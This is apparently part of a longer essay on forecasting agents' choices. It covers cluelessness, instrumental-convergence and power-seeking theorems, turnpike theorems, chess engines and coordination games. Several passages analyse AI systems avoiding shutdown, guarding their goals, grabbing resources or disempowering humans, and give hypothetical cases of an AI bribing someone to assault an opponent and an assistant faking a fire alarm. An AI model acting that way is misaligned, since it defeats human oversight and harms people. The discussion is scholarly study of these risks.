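Lenman objected that when so much is at stake in the distant future, the good an agent can foresee is merely "a drop in the ocean" and gives him only a very weak reason to act. Chappell replies that the strength of the reason depends on the size of the foreseeable good, not on how much else is at stake. Saving a life is worth just as much when larger and unknowable things are also at stake. This is correct for an agent who maximises expected utility, because adding the same expected value to both options can't change which one ranks higher.

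### When the evidence points both ways

Greaves distinguished these cases from complex cluelessness, in which an agent has reasons to think an act will be systematically good for the distant future, other reasons to think it will be systematically bad, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, preventing children from dying of malaria may lead to a permanently larger population. Some people think a larger population would be good for the world, and others think the world already has too many people. An agent may be confident that the population will grow and unsure only whether that would be good, so the effects don't cancel out the way random accidents of conception do.

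Suppose the clinic treats malaria, and the donor thinks its effect on population size will be worth either +100 or −100 units in the long run. The school has no such effect. If q is his probability that the effect is good, his long-run estimate for the clinic is 100q − 100(1 − q), or 200q − 100. He funds the clinic if q is above 0.495, so lowering q from 0.50 to 0.49 makes him fund the school instead.

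A forecaster can't know his q that precisely. If she knows only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, with every value equally likely, she should give the clinic a 52.5% chance. Even if she had read everything he has about population, she might be unable to improve on this, because the evidence doesn't determine how to weigh the considerations. The critic's complaint is fully justified here. The donor has coherent values and a clear decision rule, but his choice depends on a difference of one percentage point in a belief that nobody knows how to check.

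The donor might think that the evidence doesn't justify any single value of q. Some philosophers propose that people in this position should have imprecise credences, meaning a range of probabilities. If the donor's range for q runs from 0.4 to 0.6, his long-run estimate runs from −20 to +20, and the clinic's overall lead runs from −19 to +21.

Expected-utility maximisation requires a single probability for each outcome, so it no longer determines the donor's choice. He needs a further rule for choosing when he has more than one probability for the same outcome, and several rules exist.

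| How he handles the range | What he funds |
|---|---|
| Uses the middle of the range | The clinic |
| Ignores effects whose direction he can't judge | The clinic |
| Picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest | The school |
| Rejects an option only if another is better throughout the range | Either |

A forecaster who knew the donor's values and his whole range of probabilities would still not know what he was going to do. She would also need to learn his decision rule, which she could take for granted in the simple cases, and he may not have settled on one. If he follows the last rule in the table, even knowing the rule would not help her predict his choice.

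That rule also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. Chappell worries that imprecise credences may imply that a donor has as much reason to support an imaginary For Malaria Foundation as the real Against Malaria Foundation. He prefers to keep the initial judgement that saving a child's life is good until somebody shows how to improve on that judgement. An agent that agrees with Chappell is easy to predict, because it acts on the benefits it can see.

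People's approach may depend on how much money they direct. Chappell suggests that someone giving a few hundred dollars will often do best to ignore complex cluelessness, because they have little chance of resolving it quickly. A grant-maker who directs billions has more reason to investigate. A forecaster might therefore expect small donors to act on near-term benefits, but be less sure what large donors will do, even if both care equally about the distant future.

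### When the critic is right

The critic's argument holds for an agent who gives distant outcomes almost as much weight as near ones, believes he can partly predict how his options affect them, and relies on details the forecaster can't reproduce. The near-term difference between the options must also be small compared with how much those details can change his long-run estimate. Choices between similar projects with disputed long-run effects probably meet these conditions quite often.

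The critic went further and said that no realistic amount of information about Yudkowsky's beliefs could solve the problem, though he had already said that he had no complaint about the amount of information available to him. He objected that Yudkowsky acted on differences in the distant future that the critic considered morally irrelevant. Better forecasts wouldn't remove this disagreement about values, but it doesn't make forecasting impossible, because the critic could have predicted plenty of actions that he disapproved of.

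Even people who care mostly about the distant future sometimes face choices that are easy to predict. Chappell notes that proponents of longtermism, which gives great weight to effects on the far future, think that reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) has robustly positive long-run value. If the donor puts that value at about 50 units, and the forecaster's uncertainty about his figure has a spread of 10, she can be practically certain that he will choose it over the school. She would be less certain if he had to choose between two ways of reducing the risk, each with a long-run value of about 50 and its own spread of 10. If the two estimates were independent and one option was better by 1 unit in the near term, she could give only a 53% chance that he would choose it.

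## What can be predicted when final goals are distant or unknown

People with very different long-term goals often need the same few things first, so a forecaster can sometimes predict their early steps without knowing those goals. For example, she may not know whether a donor will fund a clinic or a school, but still be sure that he would welcome more money to give away, because money would help with either project and with most others she hasn't thought of.

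### Goals that serve other goals

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to reach other goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share a few of these goals unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. He expected such systems to improve themselves, protect their utility functions from modification, avoid harm to themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He allowed for some exceptions, such as systems that would want to change their own utility functions.

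Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so a forecaster can infer little about what an agent ultimately wants from how intelligent it is. He also argues that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate goals, because achieving these would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations (the instrumental convergence thesis). The intermediate goals he lists are surviving, keeping the same final goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

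Agents share these goals because an agent that no longer exists can't work towards its final goal, and one whose goals have changed will work towards something else. Better thinking leads to better decisions, better technology produces more from fewer resources, and time, matter and energy are useful for almost anything. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, Bostrom and Omohundro thought forecasters should use these shared goals to predict what a superintelligent system would do.

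A small calculation shows how this can work. An agent stands in front of two doors. The first leads to a single end state, and the second leads to a hall where the agent can choose among three others. The forecaster knows the layout but nothing about the agent's goal, so she treats the values of the four end states as independent random draws from the same distribution. Each of the four is then equally likely to be the best. Three of them are behind the second door, so the agent will go through it 3 times in 4. With m end states behind the first door and n behind the second,

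$$P(\text{second door}) = \frac{n}{m+n}$$

If the second door leads to 99 end states and the first to one, the forecaster can be 99% confident that the agent will take the second. She needs no information about the agent's values, but she relies on its beliefs. An agent that wrongly thinks the second door opens onto a brick wall will take the first.

### The general theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a more general version in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). Their setting is a finite Markov decision process, a finite set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them after each action. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent always chooses the actions that bring the most reward.

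The result applies to any reward function and doesn't require the goal to be random. It concerns every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. If the four end states have four different values, there are 24 ways to assign them, and 18 of these put the highest value behind the second door. More generally, suppose that relabelling states can turn everything the agent could end up doing after one choice into part of what it could end up doing after another. The theorem says that the second choice is then best under at least as many reassignments as the first. What the agent could end up doing includes staying in an end state forever and repeating a cycle of states.

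This version applies to an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future, without discounting. Turner and colleagues have another result that holds for every discount factor, but it requires the whole routes to match, not only where they end. At a discount factor of zero, the agent considers only the next state. If the forecaster has the same uncertainty about every state's reward, she has no reason to expect the agent to choose one door over the other.

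To see the effect of patience, suppose the agent also cares about what is immediately behind each door. Its values for the two entrances and the four end states are independent draws from the same bell curve, and it multiplies the end states' values by a weight w.

| Weight on the end state, w | Chance of choosing the second door |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 10 | 75% |

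Here an agent is easier to predict the more it cares about the distant outcome, whereas the donor became harder to predict. The clinic and the school each led to one uncertain future, so the donor's distant concerns could favour either. The second door leaves three futures open, and the agent can pick the one it likes best.

An agent usually can't leave the shutdown state, so under most ways of reassigning rewards to states, an agent that maximises its average reward does better by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. A player who dies at once sees the same "game over" screen forever, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive for now, even if they are nothing like the game's real score.

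"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If the values of the end states are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the hall behind the second door has a power of 0.75 and the room behind the first has 0.5. Seeking power in this sense means keeping useful options open, and needn't involve controlling anyone.

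The theorem assumes that the agent chooses perfectly and can see which state it is in. Irregular randomness in the environment can also prevent the two sets of outcomes from matching. A follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), does not assume perfect choice. It covers many decision-making procedures that somebody could redirect towards different outcomes, including any that depends only on the outcomes' expected utilities.

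The theorem alone still doesn't give a forecaster a probability. The 18 assignments out of 24 give her 75% only if she thinks all 24 are equally likely, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others. If she knows that most people who reach these doors want what is behind the first, she should predict the first.

### Turnpikes in economic growth

Economists had already found that plans with different end goals can be nearly the same for a long stretch in the middle. They named the effect after the turnpike, a fast toll road. On a long enough journey, a driver does best to detour to the turnpike, stay on it for most of the trip and leave it near his destination. Someone who doesn't know the destination can therefore still predict most of the route.

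In a growth model, the turnpike is the path of investment and production that would be best if the plan never had to end. Suppose a government has to leave the economy with a particular stock of factories and machines on a set date. The later the date, the more closely the government's best plan resembles the turnpike, according to HET Website's *Optimal Growth*.

McKenzie (1976), in *Turnpike Theory*, proved results of this kind by adding up the value that a plan loses when it departs from the turnpike. In a simplified version, C is the most that it can cost to join the turnpike at the start and leave it in time to reach the target, and ℓ is the least that a plan loses in each year it spends far from the turnpike. The number of years N that the best plan spends far away then satisfies

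$$N \le \frac{C}{\ell}$$

Suppose joining the turnpike loses the government at most C = 30, and each year away from it loses at least ℓ = 2. The best plan then spends at most 15 years away, because 16 years away would lose at least 32 and the government would do better to join. This limit is the same for a plan of any length, so it guarantees only 5 years near the turnpike in a 20-year plan but 185 in a 200-year plan.

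For this to work, the target must be reachable from the turnpike with a loss of value that doesn't grow with the length of the plan, and each year spent far from the turnpike must add a definite loss. McKenzie's model lets conditions change over time but contains no uncertainty about them. Two governments must also agree on how the economy works and how much each year's consumption is worth. If they differ only in their final targets, a forecaster can predict most of what both will do.

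When planners care only about what they have at the end, they don't even have to agree about consumption. *A Twisted Turnpike* (Keeler, 1970) starts from a version in which the turnpike is the path on which all stocks grow together, in fixed proportions, as fast as possible. That path depends on what the economy can produce, so a planner who ultimately wants mostly steel and one who wants mostly wheat should both stay near it for most of a long plan.

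### Investors with distant horizons

A similar result holds for investors who want to spend all their money on a distant date. Huberman and Ross (1983), in *Portfolio Turnpike Theorems, Risk Aversion, and Regularly Varying Utility Functions*, studied when such an investor's best portfolio settles down as the date moves further away. The answer depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how reluctant somebody with wealth w is to gamble a given fraction of it:

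$$R(w) = -\frac{w\,U''(w)}{U'(w)}$$

U′ is the extra utility from a little more wealth, and U″ is the rate at which it changes as wealth grows. Huberman and Ross showed that the portfolio converges if and only if R approaches a fixed number as wealth increases, though the "if" part needs important further conditions. Over a long period, an investor expects his money to grow a great deal, so his portfolio today depends mostly on how he would feel about risk if he were rich. Two investors who would feel the same about risk when rich can hold nearly the same portfolio now, even if they feel differently at their present wealth.

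Suppose two investors each have 100. The first has a utility of ln(w), so his relative risk aversion, R, is 1 at every level of wealth, and he keeps 60% of his money in shares. The second has to repay a debt of 50 on the final date, and his utility is ln(w − 50). His R is 2 at a wealth of 100 but only 1.05 at 1,000. He buys enough safe bonds, which pay 3% a year, to cover the debt and invests the rest as the first investor would.

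| Years until the final date | First investor's money in shares | Second investor's money in shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 31% |
| 10 | 60% | 38% |
| 50 | 60% | 53% |
| 100 | 60% | 58% |

The debt matters less over a long period because a small sum in bonds will grow enough to repay it. A forecaster who knows the date is a century away can nearly ignore the debt, but she still has to know the value that R approaches. If a third investor's R stayed near 3 however rich he became, he would hold only about a third as much in shares as the first investor, over any period. Ross (1999) describes the portfolios of investors with a constant R as "attractors" for everybody else's.

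The table also shows how slowly the portfolios can converge. With ten years left, a forecaster who ignored the debt would still be wrong by 22 percentage points. In *Portfolio turnpikes*, Dybvig, Rogers and Back proved more general theorems of this kind and then criticised their usefulness, partly because convergence often takes too long to matter.

### Objections from random desires

The economists at least assume that agents want wealth or goods of some kind. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a forecaster could predict about a superintelligent agent whose desires she knew nothing about. He assigns a separate random value to every way the world might turn out, assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and asks whether it would favour the goals on Bostrom's list.

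An agent whose final goals are unknown is usually equally likely to prefer either of two acts. In the two-door example, it has a 75% chance of choosing the second door only because it can later choose among the three end states behind it. If a coin or a die picked the end state instead, that chance would fall to 50%.

Gallow finds three weak tendencies. The first is to leave less to chance when there are more than two options. If an agent can choose either of two certain prizes or a lottery over three others, and the value it places on each prize is drawn from the same bell curve, it picks the lottery 29% of the time, rather than the third of the time expected if all three options were equally likely. This is because the lottery's value is an average over three prizes, which is less likely than the value of a single prize to be the highest.

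The second is to prefer choices that lead to further choices. In Gallow's example, the agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when it takes one. With ten prizes of unknown value, it waits on the first day nine times in ten.

The third tendency is to keep its own desires. Suppose the agent can either keep them and later choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make it choose the first prize. Since it might also care whether its desires change, there are three possible outcomes: either prize with its desires kept, or the first prize with them changed. If all three have independent random values, the agent keeps its desires two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even this tendency, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

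An agent can prefer options that lead to further choices without preferring survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many plans play at least once, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Gallow also warns that one action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Somebody asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

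Gallow's method depends on treating the agent's desires as completely unstructured. It gives unrelated random values to "alive with the prize" and "dead without it", and does the same for every other detail. Most goals people have thought of have more structure. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π wants more digits in nearly all circumstances, and it can calculate more of them with a working computer. He would reply that expecting such structure in an unknown superintelligence projects human desires onto it. That is a fair reply about alien minds, but a forecaster predicting people or companies already knows that their desires have this structure.

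Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne take a middle position. They accept that an agent, like most nation-states, might want power but not enough to destroy its rivals, and they think the exact strength of convergence arguments is still under investigation.

### From useful to pursued

Another objection is that agents often don't pursue things that would be useful to them. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, says that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow similarly says that becoming a billionaire would help him but would take more time and effort than he thinks the money is worth.

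The two-door calculation left out such costs. Suppose again that the values of the end states are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but that going through the second door now costs the agent c. The chance that it chooses that door is

$$P(\text{second door}) = \frac{3}{4} - c + \frac{c^4}{4}$$

If the second door carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent has a 65% chance of choosing it. At 0.25 the chance is 50%, so the forecaster has no reason to predict one door over the other. At 0.5 it is 27%, so she should predict the first door, even though the second still gives the agent more options.

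Thorstad mainly addresses the argument that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. He distinguishes the claims that power would be useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. In his view, Turner and colleagues show at most that agents will tend to keep options open and avoid being shut down. He adds that their theorem assumes almost nothing about the people who design these systems, who won't choose goals at random.

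Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but say it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also admit they don't yet understand when seeking power, in their sense, takes power away from others.

Caring about others may not be enough to stop an agent from taking what they need. Thorstad discusses a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent can move resources between regions of the universe. The agent will take a region's resources if it could gain more by using them elsewhere than the most it could lose by harming that region. Thorstad replies that designers could make the agent place a high value on the region where humans live, and that the model gives no reason to expect a low one. The disagreement is then about how strongly real systems will care about humans,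 which no theorem about arbitrary goals can settle.

Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), offers some evidence that they might care enough. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up its research. It answered that it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise the problem, but its answer may be no better evidence of how it would act than the job applicant's claim that she plans to stay. Thorstad acknowledges that a system which wanted to disempower people would have no reason to tell them.

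An ordinary forecaster needs to know only whether the agent will take a useful step given the effort or sacrifice it requires, which is much less than a proof of catastrophe. She can safely predict that a donor will sign a form to add to his fund, but not that he will spend ten years in a job he hates to do so.

### Kinds of act, and when the forecast fails

Even when convergence works, it usually lets the forecaster predict only a kind of act. She gives 75% to the second door but only 25% to any particular end state. She may be confident that the donor will raise money, keep some in reserve and look for better information, but have no idea which charity he will choose. Yudkowsky's ten years of fundraising fit this pattern, since people with many different plans for the far future would have wanted the money. Convergence doesn't help the forecaster predict whether the donor will choose the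 clinic or the school if both use up the same grant and leave him equally free afterwards.

The observer's advantage also shrinks as the agent approaches its goal. Once the agent is in the hall behind the second door, it has to choose one of three end states, and she can only guess which. A government near the end of its plan turns from steps that serve many goals to its own target, and an investor with a year left has to allow for his debt. On the last day of a plan, more money is useful only to an agent that wants money for its own sake or can still spend it.

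The forecast can also fail at the start, if a present act matters directly to the goal. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving its own mind first would delay the milk. Similarly, if the agent attaches an extra value of 0.25 to the first door itself, perhaps because it promised to use that door, this has the same effect as subtracting 0.25 from the value of the second, and the forecaster is back to 50%. To do better, she would have to learn about the promise.

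A forecaster may also not know how far ahead the agent is looking. Suppose two governments are both near the turnpike, with targets that take about five years to reach from it. If one has 40 years left and the other has five, the first will stay on it and the second will soon leave it. Their records so far could be identical, so a forecaster who relied on them would be wrong about the second government just as it began to act on its particular goal.

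## Agents that reason better than the forecaster

A forecaster who knows exactly what an agent wants can still fail to predict its actions if the agent reasons better than she does. Chess is convenient for studying this because everyone knows the players are trying to win. A beginner who plays a strong chess program can be almost sure that she will lose, but she has little idea which moves will beat her.

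### Vingean uncertainty

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge planned a story about the first human with amplified intelligence but never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, names a forecaster's state of mind after Vinge. A forecaster in this state is less sure of an agent's exact actions because the agent is so intelligent, but more sure of how those actions will turn out.

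The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. If a forecaster could predict every move Deep Blue would make, she could play as well as Deep Blue by making the move she predicted in each position. She doesn't play that well, so there must be moves she can't predict. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict all its moves either, even though they knew it would try to win.

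*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) describes cheats who play above their strength by setting a chess engine (a program that plays chess) to a very high level and copying the moves it suggests.

She could predict nearly every move Deep Blue makes and still be a much weaker player, so the argument doesn't show that most of its moves will surprise her. If she predicts each move correctly 95% of the time, and her errors are independent, she gets all 40 moves of a game right only 13% of the time. In the other games she plays at least one move that Deep Blue wouldn't, and one bad move can lose a game.

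### What the argument requires

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who knows the basic strategy of noughts and crosses plays it perfectly, so a superior intelligence can't outplay them or surprise them with a brilliant move.

When an agent reasons better than the forecaster, its moves are hard to predict, but the result is still easy to predict if the agent is also clearly stronger than its opponent. An amateur watching Deep Blue play Kasparov could not have predicted the moves or, with any confidence, the winner. The gap between chess engines and the best human players has since grown. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) gives one version of the engine Stockfish about 3,300 points on Elo, the standard measure of chess strength, compared with 2,872 for the world champion Magnus Carlsen in January 2020.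 According to the Elo formula, the engine should score about 92 points in 100 games against him, with a draw counting as half a point. This comparison is rough because engines and people are rated on separate lists.

Finally, the forecaster has to know the agent's goal. An equally skilled program that was trying to lose would also make baffling moves, and a forecaster who thought it was trying to win would confidently predict the wrong result.

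A reader of the Arbital page objected that somebody could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its calculations with pen and paper. This is true in principle, since the forecaster could have the whole program, so she lacks computing power rather than knowledge of the program. But the reader accepted that the calculations would take an unfeasible amount of time, and the forecast would be useless if it came after the game had ended.

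### A player that moves at random

Many agents are hard to predict without being skilled. Arbital describes a hypothetical chess player called RandomBlue. On each turn, the forecaster assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue could make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a fair chance against RandomBlue, whose moves are drawn from her own guesses.

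Her reaction to a surprising move should also depend on which program makes it. If Deep Blue makes a move that she gave a 2% chance, it has probably found an advantage that she missed, so she should lower her estimate of her own chances. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably picked a bad one by chance, so she should raise her estimate. Arbital notes that she can hold these different expectations only because she lacks the computing power to trace her probabilities through to the end of the game.

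An invented example shows how the two forecasts come apart. An agent examines n options, whose values are independent draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. It sees every value and takes the best option, and it wins if that option is worth more than 2. The forecaster can't tell the options apart, so she has a 1 in n chance of naming the one it takes. Its chance of winning is

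$$P(\text{win}) = 1 - \Phi(2)^n$$

where Φ(2), the chance that a single option is worth less than 2, is about 0.977.

| Options | Chance that she names the choice | Chance of winning with the best option | Chance of winning with a random option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 21% | 2% |
| 100 | 1% | 90% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 2% |

As the number of options grows, the forecaster becomes less able to predict the agent's choice but more confident that the agent will succeed. An agent that picks at random becomes just as hard to predict, but no more likely to succeed.

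### Weaker agents in unfamiliar places

An agent can also surprise a forecaster who reasons better than it does, if it looks for solutions where she doesn't. Suppose the commuter cycles to work through back streets she has never seen. She can't predict his turns, even if his route is slower than the bus. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* suggests that most anecdotes about programs doing surprising things can be seen as examples of this.

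An unexpected action isn't good evidence that the agent is clever, so the forecaster needs to know how the agent's earlier unexpected actions turned out. If a commuter has taken strange routes for a year and always arrived early, the forecaster should expect the next strange route to get the commuter there early too.

### How well engines predict people

Vinge argued that a weaker player can't predict every move of a stronger one. A stronger player can't necessarily predict a weaker one either, and chess engines are rather bad at predicting weaker players' moves.

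The usual measure is move matching, which *Chess Performance Benchmarking* defines as the fraction of a player's moves that match an engine's choice. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) applied it to games between players rated 1100 to 1900 on Lichess, a free chess website. They left out the opening moves, which many players memorise, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves, depending on the players' ratings and how far ahead it searched. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46%.

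The strongest versions of Stockfish predicted human chess moves better than weakened versions did at almost every level of human skill. An engine that couldn't search as far ahead lost more games, but it didn't make the same mistakes as a person.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then adapted Leela's design to build Maia, which predicts human moves instead of finding the best ones. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players of similar strength. The best version matched 52.9% of moves, and each version was most accurate for players rated close to those in its training games.

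*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine versions with a single model that takes both players' ratings into account. Its results cover stronger players.

| Players' rating | Stockfish | Leela | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| 1600 to 2000 | 40% | 44% | 54% |
| Over 2000 | 45% | 49% | 54% |

Only about a tenth of Lichess players have a rating over 2000, and even their moves matched Stockfish's first choice less than half the time. The rate is probably higher for grandmasters, since it rises with skill throughout the table.

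### Why the best move isn't the best forecast

Some of the engines' wrong predictions have little to do with human reasoning, since most positions offer several reasonable moves, as Dennett noted. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that all their models predicted better when the best move beat the second best by a wider margin. The strongest versions of Stockfish and Leela they compared chose the same move in only 47% of positions, although both play extremely well and have the same aim.

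Top chess players may avoid an engine's first choice on purpose. *Game Intelligence* (2023), an analysis of more than a billion moves, points out that elite players all prepare with engines. They already know the recommended moves, which often lead to draws.

But positions with several good moves can't explain why Maia predicts people better than the engines do, since all of them were given the same positions. The engines are built to win, which is also the player's goal. They are very good at finding the best move, but they have no information about how a person looks for a move or what he is likely to overlook. Maia learns this from records of human games, and it doesn't work through possible continuations. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let Maia search ahead as an engine does, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

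A forecaster can still use an engine's evaluations if she allows for the player's limitations. Regan and Haworth, in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, describe a player's skill with two numbers, sensitivity and consistency. Roughly, sensitivity measures how well he notices small differences between moves, and consistency measures how reliably he avoids bad ones. Both serve a similar purpose to β, which measured an agent's reliability in inverse planning. *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* explains how to use a player's rating to calculate a probability for every legal move, and then how often he should agree with the engine. If he agrees far more often than that, he may be cheating, so a forecaster may be able to tell that somebody better is choosing a player's moves even if she can't predict them.

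### Newer models of human play

Programs have become modestly better at predicting people's chess moves since 2020. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared several programs on the same 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game.

| Model | Year | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 2020 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | 52.0% |
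| Allie | 2024 | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 57.1% |

In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) built Allie like a language model. It reads a game as a sequence of moves and predicts the next one. GPT-3.5, a general language model not designed for chess, predicted 53.7% of the moves, more than Maia-2 did.

Maia-3 still mispredicts about three moves in seven. Monroe and colleagues think the reasons differ between weak and strong players. Weak players' ideas are simple, but they apply them inconsistently, and prediction accuracy seems to level off at around 50% however good the model is. For these players, knowing the previous few moves helps most, probably because those moves reveal something about who is playing. Strong players are more consistent, but their moves are harder to work out. Making the model larger improved its predictions of strong play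 several times as much as its predictions of weak play.

This fits Vinge's argument quite well. A strong player has reasons for their moves, and a forecaster who gets better at chess can discover more of those reasons. Much of a weak player's unpredictability would remain even for a perfect forecaster. Monroe and colleagues don't know whether the best possible accuracy keeps rising with the player's skill. Their own model's accuracy drops for players rated above about 2600, but this may only mean that the model isn't good enough yet.

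### Welcome and unwelcome surprises

An unexpected move by Deep Blue probably means that it has found something the forecaster missed, which is bad news if it is playing against her and good news if it is advising her. The critic in the LessWrong thread applied this to people, saying that someone more intelligent who shared his values might well be unpredictable to him, but not dangerous, because the surprises would usually be pleasant.

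If the agent's goals oppose hers, the forecaster can expect to lose without knowing what to guard against. In chess she knows that the winning move will be a legal one, but in other settings it may fall outside the game. Arbital gives the example of a program that can't beat a person at noughts and crosses, so it turns some of its transistors into a radio, connects to the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Sometimes she couldn't recognise the winning move even if she saw it in advance. Someone in the eleventh century could understand cooling a house with river water, but he couldn't tell from a sketch of an air conditioner that it would do the same, because he wouldn't know the facts that make it work.

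The critic's claim holds only if the goals are the same. Two chess players both want to win, and two commuters may both want the last taxi, but in each pair only one can get what he wants. The agent's beliefs matter as well. A brilliant assistant who cares only about getting a commuter to work on time may still send him to wait for a bus that no longer runs if the assistant has last year's timetable.

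The example with 100 options can put numbers on both conditions. The best of the 100 is worth 2.51 to the agent on average. Suppose the forecaster could examine only three options herself, and would judge them perfectly. The best of three would be worth 0.85 to her on average. If she lets the agent choose instead, she gets

$$\text{average value to her} = 2.51 \times \rho \times r$$

where ρ is the correlation between the agent's values and hers, and r is the correlation between its estimates of the options and what they are really worth to it.

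| Match between values, ρ | Accuracy of its beliefs, r | Average value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −1.25 |
| −1 | 1 | −2.51 |

If the agent fully shares her values, it can have much less accurate beliefs than hers and still choose better for her, because it considers so many more options. Requiring its beliefs to be at least as accurate as hers is therefore safe, but stricter than this example needs. If its values only partly match hers and its beliefs are poor, she does better to choose for herself. If its values are opposed to hers, she is worse off the more accurate its beliefs are.

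The formula assumes that the agent's values match the forecaster's equally well for every option. She can check this only for options she has thought of, and an agent that reasons better than she does will often choose one she hasn't. Suppose the commuter has watched his assistant choose sensibly between buses and taxis for months. One morning the assistant gets him to work on time by reporting a false fire alarm, which delays everyone else's meeting. He could not have learned whether the assistant minded lying by watching it choose between buses and taxis.

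She may also have trouble telling a welcome surprise from an unwelcome one at the time. A brilliant sacrifice in chess looks like a blunder until the next few moves are played. Suppose she is 90% sure that a donor shares her goals, and he then makes a grant that looks harmful to her. If he would do this 5% of the time with her goals and 20% of the time with different ones, her confidence should fall to 69%. She could wait an hour to see who won a chess game, but if the grant's benefits are expected in two hundred years, she can only look at how his earlier surprises turned out on questions that were settled sooner.

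## Agents that predict each other

The commuter would have taken the same taxis whether or not anyone was predicting him. But when an agent is also predicting his forecaster, his best act depends on what she will do. If she acts on her forecast, he can see what she did and change his plans. *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* (Young, 2007) describes a feedback loop in which each player's attempts to learn about the other change what there is to learn. How much trouble this causes depends a great deal on whether the two players want the same thing.

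### Two people who want to meet

Ann and Ben have arranged to have lunch, but neither remembers whether they said the station or the café, and they can't contact each other. Meeting is worth 1 to each of them, wherever it happens, and missing each other is worth 0. If Ann thinks Ben will go to the station with probability q, going there is worth q to her and going to the café is worth 1 − q, so she should go to the station if q is above one half. Ben can reason the same way about Ann. They have identical values and know it, but neither can work out from this where to go.

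This game has three Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own. Both can go to the station, both can go to the café, or each can toss a fair coin, in which case they meet half the time. To predict where Ann will go, a forecaster needs to know how likely she thinks Ben is to go to each place. That depends on how likely he thinks she is to go to each place, and their values don't determine either probability.

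People often manage to meet anyway. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet somebody in New York if they couldn't communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such answers focal points. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* quotes his remark that "any key that is mutually recognised as the key becomes the key". Even if the station is the first place Ann thinks of, she also has to expect Ben to expect her there.

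Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested this with two groups of about 90 people. One group answered questions such as "name a flower" however they liked. The other group answered the same questions but tried to match an unseen partner's answers.

| Question | Most common free answer | Most common answer when trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| A positive number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) |
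| A year | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) |
| A day of the year | 25 December (6%) | 25 December (44%) |
| A flower | Rose (35%) | Rose (67%) |
| Heads or tails | Heads (76%) | Heads (87%) |

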